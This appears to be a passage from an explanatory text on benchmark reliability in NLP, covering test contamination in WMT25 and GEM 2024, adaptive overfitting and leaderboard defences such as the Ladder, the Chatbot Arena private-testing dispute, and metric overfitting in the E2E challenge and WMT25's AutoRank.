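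Models available only through a company's interface are harder still to check. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) points out that companies block these models from reproducing training text word for word, which can hide what the models have memorised. The study asked language models to correct speech-recognition transcripts in West Frisian, a minority language of the Netherlands. The researchers built a new test set from text that had never been public, instead of trying to prove that the models were uncontaminated.

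Smaller languages are generally worse off because their few online texts recur in different collections. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* found that 36% of languages appeared in only one data set. If a model has trained on that data set, no other is left for testing it in that language.

### How old test sets come back

Organisers help create contaminated test sets. One of WMT's stated goals is to create a public test set, and it advises teams to develop their systems on the test sets of past years, which are the best available guide to the next one. Once released, each hidden test set becomes tuning material for the next contest, and any model developer may train on it. WMT25's rules allowed training on any public data.

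Half of GEM's data-to-text task reused the 2020 test set of WebNLG, an earlier contest. The whole set had been online for more than three years, so GEM's organisers classed all of it as "seen", including parts that had been new to systems in 2020.

A small comparison in the GEM results suggests that systems can gain on a test set that has long been public by imitating the phrasing of its references. The organisers calculated BLEU for seven systems on the same 180 WebNLG inputs, first against one of the old public references for each input and then against newly written ones. DCU-NLG-Small fell from third with the old references to sixth with the new ones, while SaarLST rose from last to fourth. Mille and colleagues note that DCU-NLG-Small included a component whose training had used BLEU on the WebNLG data, so it had presumably learned how the WebNLG writers phrased things. Chance also affects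 such rankings, since each input had only one reference.

### New texts for WMT25

The most direct remedy is to test on material that did not exist when the models were trained. Kocmi and colleagues used the most recent texts they could find and commissioned new translations of them. The news articles dated from February 2025, and the posts from Mastodon, a social network, dated from March and April. For English literature, they used the first two chapters of an amateur story that had appeared online in April.

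They could not do this everywhere. The Japanese literary texts were two short stories from 1938 and 1942, which the organisers counted as recent because a digital library had recently added them. The Czech educational material came from an online portal of school exercises. Mastodon had too few Czech posts, so the organisers used private messages that people had typed into a translation service and agreed to share. Those messages offered better protection than the recent news did, since they had never been on the public web.

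Recent texts are also sure to be absent from a model's training data only if its developers stopped collecting data before the texts appeared. Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, three months after the news articles were published and a month before the test, so the release date alone doesn't show whether its training data included them. Teams that fine-tuned their own models could train on public data up to the deadline.

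A model learns little about the Icelandic translation of an English opinion piece by seeing the original in training, so exposure to source texts matters less than it may seem. The FLORES experiments traced the inflated scores mainly to memorised text in the target language. The target-language text for WMT25 was new, even for the old Japanese stories, unless somebody had already published a similar translation, so the new translations probably protected the test more than the new sources did.

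Using new texts also makes other aims harder to meet. The WMT25 organisers wanted difficult texts, so they used a program to estimate how hard each document would be to translate and kept the hardest. This requires more documents than the test needs, and they had enough for news, speech and social media but not for literature, education or dialogue. WMT25 also did not include older texts of the same kind for comparison, so its scores cannot be used to measure how much difference the new texts made.

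### False facts and invented names in GEM 2024

The GEM data-to-text task was designed to allow such a comparison. Each input consisted of two to seven triples, which are statements made up of a subject, a property and a value, such as *Barack Obama, birth year, 1961*. Systems had to turn them into a short text. The organisers made three versions of every input:

- The factual version was true.
- The counterfactual version swapped each name or value for another of the same type, so that, for instance, Lady Gaga's birth year became 1961.
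- The fictional version used names and values that a language model had made up, such as a person called Wonyer Lator with the birth year 4397.

The properties stayed the same, so putting them into words was much the same task in each version. A system that relies on the input should do about equally well on all three, but one that gets help from memory should do worse when its memory is wrong or empty.

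The organisers did this for two sources, the WebNLG test set and 1,800 new inputs about people from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. None of the 74 properties in the new inputs occurred in WebNLG. This gave six test sets, and the organisers sampled 180 inputs from each for evaluation.

The automatic metric scores came out first, in 2024, and were confusing. On the WebNLG inputs, the seven systems' average BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 100) was 29.3 for factual inputs, 24.8 for counterfactual ones and 23.7 for fictional ones. RDFpyrealb, which uses hand-written rules and no language model, fell about as much as the average on the counterfactual inputs, from 26.4 to 21.7, so its drop can't be explained by the expected cause, a reliance on memorised facts. On the Wikidata inputs, the six participating systems averaged higher BLEU for counterfactual inputs (27.6) than for factual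 ones (24.0), and the organisers could not explain why.

Each version had its own references, and BLEU depends on how closely the outputs happen to match them. The human ratings avoid this problem because they do not use references. In *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025) had at least two people rate every text from 1 to 7 on four criteria. Raters were instructed to compare the text with the input and ignore whether the text was true. A model's own knowledge should do most harm on the "no additions" criterion, which measures whether the text contains only information from the input. The table gives the average English ratings on this criterion for WebNLG and Wikidata inputs together.

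| System | How it writes | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Prompted language models with retrieved examples | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Fine-tuned model, then a second model to join the sentences | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | Fine-tuned model | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 |
| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |
| OSU CompLing | Fine-tuned model | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 |
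| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules, then a small model to smooth the text | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 |

The five systems that contain a language model lost between 0.28 and 0.57 points on the counterfactual inputs, while the rule-based RDFpyrealb lost 0.08. This is much better evidence than the BLEU scores, because RDFpyrealb's loss shows roughly how much harder the altered inputs were. DCU-NLG-Small, which generates text with rules and then passes it to a language model, lost the most.

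The pattern also appears in the grammar ratings, where the same five systems lost 0.23 to 0.57 points on the counterfactual inputs and RDFpyrealb gained slightly. The drop would be odd if the models' only problem were inserting remembered facts. Models may write more smoothly about familiar combinations of people and places, or strange content may make raters harsher towards otherwise natural text. The ratings are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

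Sedoc and colleagues call the overall drop "rather moderate", which seems fair, since it is about a third of the gap between the best and worst systems on the factual inputs. It would still matter in a close contest. RDFpyrealb, for example, was behind DCU-NLG-PBN on the factual inputs and slightly ahead of it on the counterfactual ones. The published significance tests compare systems, not versions of the input, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The three systems that entered in Spanish also lost between 0.28 and 0.48 points on the counterfactual inputs, but one of them did slightly better on the fictional inputs than on the factual ones. A system's memory may do more damage when it contradicts the input than when it contains nothing relevant, although the English results are mixed.

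Human raters found a clear drop from the old inputs to the new ones only in the two rule-based systems, and SaarLST did better on the new inputs. The metrics had suggested a wider decline. Average BLEU for the six systems fell from 29.1 on the factual WebNLG inputs to 24.0 on the factual Wikidata ones, and the 2024 overview concluded that all systems seemed to suffer on unfamiliar data.

Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the new inputs were not new to the language models, which had all been trained on Wikipedia. RDFpyrealb had competed on the same test set in 2020, so its rules had already been applied to WebNLG's properties. A public test set can therefore also help a programmer who writes rules by hand, and previously unpublished triples can still describe facts that appear in every model's training data.

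The human ratings also partly explained the puzzling BLEU scores on the counterfactual Wikidata inputs. Raters gave almost every system lower marks on these than on the factual ones, the opposite of what BLEU had shown. Sedoc and colleagues therefore suspect that the reference texts for one or both sets were faulty, a problem that hiding references or writing them late does not prevent.

### Three hard cases

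A model released after a test set was published may have been trained on it, even if nobody did so deliberately. For example, the WMT25 sources, references and human ratings have been public since the contest, so a developer who releases a model in 2026 and reports its WMT25 score cannot claim that the test set was hidden from the model. For models whose weights anyone can download, UniAgent's organisers require that the contest supplying the test material took place after the model's release. This rule is stricter than necessary, because developers stop collecting data some time before release, but release dates are public, unlike many data collection cutoffs.

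The rule depends on a downloaded file not changing, so it does not work for commercial models, which companies can update under the same name, or for downloaded models that a team has since trained further. For these models, UniAgent's organisers rely on test material from contests whose papers have not yet appeared.

If a system can search the web, the date of its model's training data hardly matters, because the system can read today's web. For GEM's summarisation task, the organisers collected BBC articles from 2023 and 2024 to reduce the risk of contamination, and used the bold paragraph at the top of each web page as the reference summary. A system with a search tool could have found the page and copied that paragraph. The one team that entered did not use such a tool, so the results were not affected. In WMT25, a search would have found the news article but not the new reference translation.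 Organisers who allow web search need answers that are not online, and those who want to forbid it need something like TIRA's sandbox, because they cannot tell from an output whether the system searched.

When a published test set becomes a benchmark, the scores of systems whose outputs were final before publication still come from a hidden test. People may add later scores to the same table without marking that the answers were already public. A ranking that mixes the two may favour newer systems simply because they had more chances to be exposed to the answers.

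Keeping the material private permanently would avoid this, but then outsiders couldn't look for faults like those in GEM's references. GEM's organisers compromised by publishing half of their system outputs and ratings in 2025 and holding back the other half for a later release. The split could be especially useful for checking language-model judges. If a future judge agrees much more closely with the published human ratings than with the unpublished ones, it has probably trained on the published ratings.

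## How repeated submissions wear out a test set

A test set can lose its value even if nobody outside the organising team ever sees the references. Each reported score reveals a little about the references, and a team that receives scores during a contest can use them to choose its next submission. Its score may then overstate how well its system performs on similar material, which is called adaptive overfitting. The size of this gap depends mainly on how many scores the team receives before its final submission and how many items the test set contains.

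### When every system is fixed in advance

Suppose that a test set has n = 1,000 items and that a metric gives each output a score between 0 and 1. A system's published score is its average over those items, and its true score is the average it would get over an endless supply of similar items. The two differ because chance decided which items the organisers drew. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often they differ by more than a margin ε:

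P(|published score − true score| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To find the margin that holds at least 95% of the time, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) = √(3.69 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043

On a scale of 0 to 100, one system's published score is therefore within about 4.3 points of its true score.

With 50 systems, there are 50 chances that a score is badly off. The probability that at least one of them is cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, a rule called the union bound. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use it to extend the inequality to k systems, which multiplies the right-hand side by k:

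ε = √(ln(2k/0.05) / 2n) = √(ln 2,000 / 2,000) = √(7.60 / 2,000) ≈ 0.062

So all 50 scores are within about 6.2 points of their true values. The margin has grown by less than two points because k appears only inside a logarithm. With a million systems, the margin would be only 9.4 points.

These margins are generous because Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which every item scores either 0 or 1. But they hold only if nobody used information about the test items to build or choose any of the systems. A contest with a single deadline and no early scores meets that condition, as long as the test set has not leaked in some other way.

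### Guessing the way to 69%

Now suppose the test has 1,000 yes/no questions, a coin toss decided each correct answer, and the organisers return a score after every submission. No system can have a true accuracy above 50%. Blum and Hardt describe a "boosting attack" that can still get a much higher score. The version here differs slightly from theirs.

1. Someone submits 400 files of random answers. Each scores close to 50%, but the scores typically miss 50% by a point or two.
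2. Whenever a file scores under 50%, the attacker flips all its answers, so a score of 48.5% becomes 51.5%. The 400 files now average about 51.3%.
3. For each question, the attacker takes the majority answer among the 400 files and submits the result.

On a given question, about 205 of the 400 files are right on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. The majority vote is right if more than 200 files are. Since 200 is half a standard deviation below the average, this happens about 69% of the time, so the final file scores about 69% on the leaderboard. It would score 50% on 1,000 new questions. Blum and Hardt's version discards the files that score under half instead of flipping them, and would reach about 64% with the same numbers.

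The gain comes from adding up many tiny advantages. A random file's score has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, so after flipping, each file beats guessing by about 0.4/√n on average. Across k files, the expected surplus of correct votes is 0.4k/√n, while the standard deviation of the vote count is only √k/2. The ratio is 0.8√(k/n), so the gain grows like √(k/n) until the score gets close to 100%. Picking the luckiest of the 400 files would give a score of about 55%, because the highest of k random scores exceeds 50% by an amount that grows only like √(log k / n).

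| Random files scored | Margin if all systems were fixed in advance (points) | Gain from the majority vote (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.9 | 5 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 400 | 7.0 | 19 |
| 1,600 | 7.4 | 34 |

The earlier bound covers 401 files fixed before the contest, but the final file depended on 400 scores, and different scores would have led to a different file. The union bound must therefore count every file that the attacker might have submitted. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives this count. A score on n questions can take n + 1 values, so a person who follows a fixed strategy for k rounds might submit any of up to (n + 1)^(k−1) systems. The logarithm of that number is roughly k × ln n, compared with ln k when the files are fixed in advance. For 400 submissions and 1,000 questions, the resulting margin is over 100 points, so the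 bound guarantees nothing.

Reusing a test set can inflate scores even when nobody cheats. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst following a common routine on random noise, with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables. She kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, combined the 500 strongest into a classifier and checked it on the held-out set. It scored over 63%, although no classifier could truly exceed 50%. She had already used the held-out data to choose the variables, so it could no longer fairly test the classifier.

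### Three ways to protect the scores

Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, the organisers choose a step size, such as one point, and keep a record of the team's best score so far. If a new submission beats the record by more than the step, they report its score, rounded to the nearest step, as the new record. Otherwise they report the old record again. In the random-answer attack, most submissions then get the same reported score, so the attacker cannot tell which of them scored above half.

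The rule works because a score between 0 and 1 can rise by a fixed step only a limited number of times. This keeps the number of possible histories small enough for the union bound to be useful again. However a team chooses its k submissions to a test set of n examples, the error in its best reported score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which depends on k only through a logarithm. Blum and Hardt also give a version that doesn't need a preset step size. It reports a new score only if it beats the old one by more than the random variation in the difference.

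They first tested this version with the boosting attack on 4,000 labels. The usual scoring on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, gave a strongly inflated result, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as it would be for random submissions fixed in advance. They then rescored 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed. That competition had little overfitting to remove, so the second test shows that the Ladder does no harm to an ordinary contest.

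The protection is weak on small test sets. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) notes that the guarantee requires a million test items to keep the error to one point. By the same calculation, 1,000 items would give an error of about ten points. A team can also defeat the rule by opening a new account for each submission, because every account starts without a record. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that works with one account. The attacker submits predictions based on one variable at a time, keeps the variable behind the last reported improvement, then repeats the search to add a second variable, and so on. Every variable kept this way fits the test labels by chance, so the final model overfits strongly.

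Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout also limits how much the scores reveal about the test set. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a system's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports the training score, so the analyst learns only that the system has not overfitted. If they differ by more than a threshold, which is itself slightly random, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy scores, it stops reporting scores. Because of the noise, no single held-out item has much effect on any reported score, an idea borrowed from methods for protecting privacy in databases. The number of scores it can report grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them involve overfitting. In the simulation with pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the 63% result.

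Thresholdout suits a data analyst better than a text generation contest. It assumes that training and held-out scores are normally close, but a fine-tuned language model can do far better on its training texts than on new ones. Such a model would use up the budget quickly, even if its builders had done nothing wrong.

Most competitions use the simpler method of splitting the test set into a public and a private part. On Kaggle, participants receive all the test inputs without the answers and don't know which part each input belongs to. The site scores every submission on both parts but shows only the public score. When the competition closes, Kaggle publishes the private scores, which decide the winner. The public scores can still be misleading during the contest, but teams can't adapt their submissions to the private part because they get no feedback from it. In Blum and Hardt's attack,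 for example, the final file was still right only half the time on the 8,000 labels that did not count towards the public score.

Splitting the test set into public and private parts makes the private score less precise. If organisers put 300 of 1,000 items in the public part, the private score uses only the other 700, and the margin of error for one system rises from 4.3 to 5.1 points.

### What happened in real competitions

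The split also lets researchers measure adaptive overfitting, because a team that has adapted to the public part should do worse on the private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little sign of adaptive overfitting. In most competitions, submissions that scored higher on the public part also scored higher on the private part, by a similar amount.

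They looked separately at the top 10% of submissions, which had presumably adapted most. A competition to predict which customers would buy car insurance had 24,532 submissions, and its best public scores were about one point too high. A competition to recognise spoken commands had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test items, but its best submissions did slightly better on the private part. Under the √(k/n) rule, one attacker controlling all those submissions could have reached a nearly perfect public score. But the submissions came from many teams that were trying to build good systems, and each team saw only a share of the scores.

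The finer statistical tests are less reassuring because they show that gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance alone would produce in most of the biggest competitions, and that the top submissions had the most unusual gaps. With a large enough test set, however, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. The competitions with big gaps usually had some other fault. One had only 90 public test items, and another drew all its data from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum but say a reliable recommendation needs broader evidence.

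Two later works on Kaggle report that the effect exists but is usually mild. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores generally move together, with considerable variation. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle competitions, found that submissions sometimes overfit the public leaderboard and therefore used the private one.

More evidence, the second example here, comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original collection procedure to gather 10,000 new photographs, then tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

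The pattern across models suggests that this drop was not severe overfitting. Later models lost the least, although adaptive overfitting should have made them lose the most, since they had benefited from more years of tuning on the same images. Each additional point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover almost exactly the original scores by keeping only the easiest of the new candidates. The study cannot fully separate the effect of harder images from that of adaptation, since both lower the scores. Kaggle's random splits avoid this problem, so the two studies support each other.

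Part of the explanation is that competing models make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Testing a new model that makes nearly the same mistakes as an old one adds little chance of a misleading score. By accounting for this similarity, Mania and colleagues could guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many models as the ordinary union bound does. That guarantee applies to models chosen in advance, and their result for models chosen in response to earlier scores needs a stronger assumption about how similar the models are.

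Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, which is that many researchers follow the Ladder rule without knowing it. They use the test score only to check whether a new system clearly beats the previous best.

### Small test sets and graded scores

This evidence predates large language models and is mostly about classification. In *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed the studies of test-set reuse and gave the same caveat, adding that overfitting may be worse on tasks with numerical answers. Their list of benchmarks with little or no overfitting includes one text benchmark, SQuAD, but its answers are short passages copied from an article.

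Generation tasks differ first in having smaller test sets. The human evaluation in GEM's 2024 task used 180 inputs per test set, far fewer than the 10,000 that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. With 180 inputs, the worst-case margin of error for a single system is about 10 points. The Kaggle competitions that showed overfitting often had small test sets.

Graded scores usually vary less from item to item than yes/no scores do, so their average is more precise. If the item scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, chance moves the average of 1,000 of them by about 1.2 points either way at the 95% level, compared with 3.1 points for yes/no answers at 50%. But a graded score also reflects small changes that a yes/no score would miss, so a team can learn more from each submission.

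The majority-vote attack has a counterpart in generation. A team can write two candidate texts for every input and submit files that mix them at random. The hidden answer for each input is the candidate that the metric scores higher, and the files' average scores gradually reveal it, even though the team never sees a reference. The team can gain at most the difference between always choosing the worse candidate and always choosing the better one, so it cannot go from nonsense to a top score. But two good paraphrases can get very different BLEU scores, as the restaurant sentences did, so the gain could easily decide a close contest, though it would vanish on new inputs.

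Many teams now fine-tune or prompt the same few language models, so their outputs probably share many faults. This similarity may keep overfitting mild in generation, as it did with image classifiers, but that is an inference from the image results.

The closest evidence from language research comes from a search task. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a public leaderboard for ranking documents by relevance to a query, with 5,793 test queries. Participants also ran their systems on 45 additional queries, which the organisers used as a private test set. The system at the top of the public leaderboard came third or fourth on average on the private queries, depending on the measure. Some adaptation to the public test set could explain the drop, but so could chance, because 45 queries are too few to distinguish good systems reliably.

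ARC Prize, a contest in which programs solve visual puzzles after seeing a few examples, is an extreme case. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, cite its organisers' admission that by 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Even if participants had fixed all 10,000 entries in advance, the margin of error would be about 25 points. They had not, so the real uncertainty could be larger. The simple attack of guessing at random fails on these puzzles because each answer is a whole grid of colours. But although the tasks stayed private, teams could still learn from the scores which kinds of method solved more of them, and build on those.

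### Choosing the best of many private variants

A team can also benefit from repeated testing without adapting anything. If it tests many versions of a system and publishes only the best score, that score is partly luck, because the top version is more likely to have benefited from chance. In 2025 this problem led to a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, a live platform that rates models by visitors' votes.

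*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies tested several unreleased variants at once under false names and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no academic laboratory doing this. Many of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, so they had both inside experience and a stake in the result.

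As an experiment, Cohere submitted two identical copies of one of its models to the site, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. A provider that could publish only the higher rating from each pair would gain several places.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It said the difference between the identical copies' ratings was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. It also said that any provider could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, under a policy that had been public since March 2024. LMArena added that votes cast after release gradually remove the effect of luck, and calculated that 50 private tests would add about 11 points to a rating based on 3,000 votes.

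The sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation does not settle this, because their paper reports in one passage that 10 variants raise the best rating by about 100 points and in another that 20 variants raise it by about 50. LMArena objected that these figures depend on an assumed spread between variants. That objection is sound, but the effect can be roughly estimated without the simulation. The identical copies had margins of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical copies would on average be rated two standard errors too high, or a little over 20 points. Luck alone therefore adds much less than 100 points, but in early 2025 it was enough to pass several rivals until new votes diluted the gain.

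Overlapping margins of error also don't rebut the main complaint, because the noisier the scores are, the more a provider gains from making extra tries and keeping the best. LMArena's better argument is that private variants really do differ, so picking the one voters like best produces a better product. That is true for the provider's customers, but the leaderboard then compares one company's best of 27 variants with another's only attempt.

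Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result need not hold for human voters. The gain may come from a better fit to the kinds of questions visitors ask rather than from learning the answers to particular test items.

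The operators have since changed some of the rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy under the site's current name, still lets providers test multiple variants before release, but it marks the score of an anonymously tested model as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived after its release. New votes are a good remedy because they serve the same purpose as Kaggle's private test set. If the operators pool them with an equal number of earlier votes, though, the bias is only halved. Leaving out the earlier votes would remove it.

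### One deadline or a live scoreboard

Most shared tasks in generation have avoided these problems through their ordinary rules. Teams submit by one deadline and see their scores afterwards, so no submission can depend on an earlier score on the same test set. In the invented restaurant contest, 20 teams made 47 submissions on 1,000 records, all final before any scores came out. The margin for all 47 is therefore about 6.1 points, even if the teams were trying to game the metric. However much they adapt to the development data, doing so will not raise their test scores.

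Each team names its primary submission before it sees any scores, so it cannot pick the luckiest of its entries. Ranking teams by the best of three submissions would favour those that sent three over those that sent one. For three equally good systems with yes/no scores near 50%, the gain would be about 1.3 points.

Human evaluation adds some protection because raters start work after the deadline, so teams cannot tune their systems to the ratings during the contest. Teams can still tune to a metric that needs no references, since they can run it themselves as often as they want. This is a different kind of overfitting because it would raise the score on any test set.

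Live scoring sites weaken the protection that a single deadline gives a test set. On Codabench, a successor to the CodaLab competition site, organisers can have a program score each upload automatically and post the result on a leaderboard. Teams find formatting errors at once, and organisers don't have to process files by hand. But if the program uses the real test set, a shared task with one deadline works like a Kaggle competition without the private test data. Roelofs and colleagues left open whether CodaLab competitions had as little overfitting as Kaggle's.

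The number of uploads that organisers allow therefore matters a great deal. If they allow five a day for two weeks, each team gets 70. With 70 scores, the majority-vote attack would gain about 8 points on a test set of 1,000 yes/no items and about 19 on one of 180. With three scores, it would gain only about 2 points on 1,000 items, which is well within the margin of error for a single system. Honest teams would gain much less, and the limits on generation scores would reduce the gains further. But most shared tasks have far fewer than 10,000 items, and leading systems are often only a point or two apart.

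Organisers can keep the convenience of a live leaderboard and avoid most of the risk by using it only for the development data. They can then open a short final phase in which the site checks the format of each file but hides the score until the deadline. If they want a live leaderboard on test material, they can rank the teams on a separate part of the test set that the site never reports on. They should also check that each team has only one account, since a team with ten accounts can make fifty uploads a day under a limit of five.

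## Scoring well on the metric without writing better text

Even with a single deadline, a team can build its system around whatever the automatic metric scores highly. This is called overfitting to the metric, and it raises the score on any test set without improving quality as people judge it.

Suppose the metric in the restaurant contest is a language-model judge that gives higher marks to long, enthusiastic sentences. One team trains its system to write "a truly delightful Italian pub, perfectly placed beside the river" instead of "an Italian pub near the river", and its score rises. The score stays up if the organisers replace their 1,000 hidden records, because the system writes about new restaurants in the same way. New records would expose a team that had adapted to the old ones, but to expose this team the organisers have to change how they score, for instance by asking customers.

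### Missing facts in the E2E challenge

Metric scores and readers' judgments can differ even if nobody trains on the metric. The best-known early case in generation is the E2E NLG Challenge of 2017–2018, organised by Jekaterina Novikova, Ondřej Dušek and Verena Rieser at Heriot-Watt University. Each input listed up to eight attributes of a restaurant, such as its name, food, price range and customer rating, and the system had to describe the restaurant in a sentence or two. Crowdworkers had written about 50,000 descriptions for some 6,000 of these lists. None of the test lists appeared in the training data.

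Seventeen institutions entered 62 systems. Most were neural sequence-to-sequence models, which learn from examples to turn one string of symbols into another, and a few used hand-written templates or grammars. The organisers computed five word-overlap metrics, including BLEU and ROUGE. They also asked crowdworkers to rate the main entries separately for naturalness and overall quality, which included how well the text matched the attributes.

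The neural systems generally did well on word overlap and naturalness, but many left attributes out unless their builders had added a step to check the content. Two neural entries without a strong check came near the top for naturalness and at the bottom for quality. The overall winner, Slug, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, was also neural, but it ranked its candidate sentences partly by how many attributes they mentioned. A template system from Darmstadt finished in the second-best group for quality despite a BLEU score well below those of the leading neural systems.

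Word overlap is a poor guide to omissions, as with the pub description that left out "Italian". In this contest, some crowdworkers had also left out attributes, so an incomplete description could match a reference exactly. The metrics also favour common phrasing, because several references are most likely to share it. The neural systems tended to produce shorter, simpler and less varied texts than the hand-built ones. Rating descriptions one at a time doesn't reveal this lack of variety either, because a rater would have to read many descriptions by one system to notice it.

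The E2E teams mostly trained their models to imitate the references. By 2025, translation metrics agreed with human judgments closely enough that many teams trained on them directly.

### How AutoRank chose the systems for human evaluation

The WMT25 translation task received 96 submissions from 36 teams, and the organisers added 24 systems of their own. People could not read all of that in every language, so the organisers used an automatic score, AutoRank, to decide which systems they would judge. It combined five metrics:

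- CometKiwi-XL is a model trained on human ratings that compares the translation with the source text.
- MetricX-24 and XCOMET-XL are also trained on human ratings, but they use a reference translation as well.
- GEMBA-ESA is a prompt that asks a language model to mark errors and give a score out of 100. The organisers ran it with two judges, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, neither of which saw the reference.

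The five metrics use different scales. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, describe how the organisers put them on one scale. For each metric, they compared a system with the others in the same language pair:

scaled score = (system's score − median score) / (best score − 25th-percentile score)

The organisers left the bottom quarter of systems out of the denominator so that one terrible entry would not push the other systems' scores into a narrow range. They then averaged the five scaled scores with equal weights and rescaled the averages so that the best of N systems got 1 and the worst got N.

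For English to Egyptian Arabic, which had 37 systems, applying the formula to the published scores of two of them gives the following.

| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT, raw | Gemini 2.5 Pro, raw | Shy-hunyuan-MT, scaled | Gemini 2.5 Pro, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| MetricX-24 (closer to zero is better) | −5.7 | −7.6 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
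| GEMBA-ESA with Command A | 76.3 | 79.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| GEMBA-ESA with GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.5 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Average | | | 0.62 | 0.32 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small model with seven billion parameters, had the highest average of all and so an AutoRank of 1.0. The lowest average was −1.68, which puts Gemini at:

1 + 36 × (0.62 − 0.32) / (0.62 + 1.68) ≈ 5.7

The published figure is 5.6 because the published metric scores are rounded. Both language-model judges rated Gemini higher than Shy-hunyuan-MT, but the three trained metrics made up three-fifths of the average. If the average had included only the two judges, Gemini would have come first and Shy-hunyuan-MT eighth.

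For each language pair, the organisers first picked the eight constrained systems (those that met limits on size and openness) with the best AutoRank. They then added the best of the remaining systems until they had 18, or a few more in some pairs. AutoRank was the official result for every system not selected.

An error in the metric could therefore keep a good system out of the human evaluation that would have revealed the error. This nearly happened in Egyptian Arabic. IRB-MT, which prompted an existing 12-billion-parameter model without any training, ranked 22nd on AutoRank. It reached human evaluation only because of the places reserved for constrained systems, and human evaluators ranked it seventh. Command A, which the organisers had also entered as a translator, ranked 15th on AutoRank and third in the human evaluation.

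### The winner that people did not choose

Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on AutoRank in every language pair except the one with Bhojpuri, an Indian language for which nobody had established that the trained metrics work. For that pair the organisers used only chrF++, which counts the short strings of letters and words that a translation shares with the reference. Gemini came first, and Shy-hunyuan-MT got 11.5 on a scale that ran to 35.

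Professional annotators then judged the selected systems, in most languages by marking each error as minor or major and giving a score out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in 14 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT did considerably worse than the leaders overall, but the gap varied greatly by language. Annotators put it in the top group for Korean, as AutoRank had, but gave it 3.2 out of 100 for Egyptian Arabic. It was still the best constrained system, in the winning group of that category for ten pairs, so its high automatic scores were partly deserved.

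Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the system may have trained on metrics related to those in AutoRank. They had warned about this problem when they published the preliminary ranking, before the human results were in. Shy-hunyuan-MT did use preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of outputs to produce more texts like the better one. Teams often use a metric to decide which output in a pair is better.

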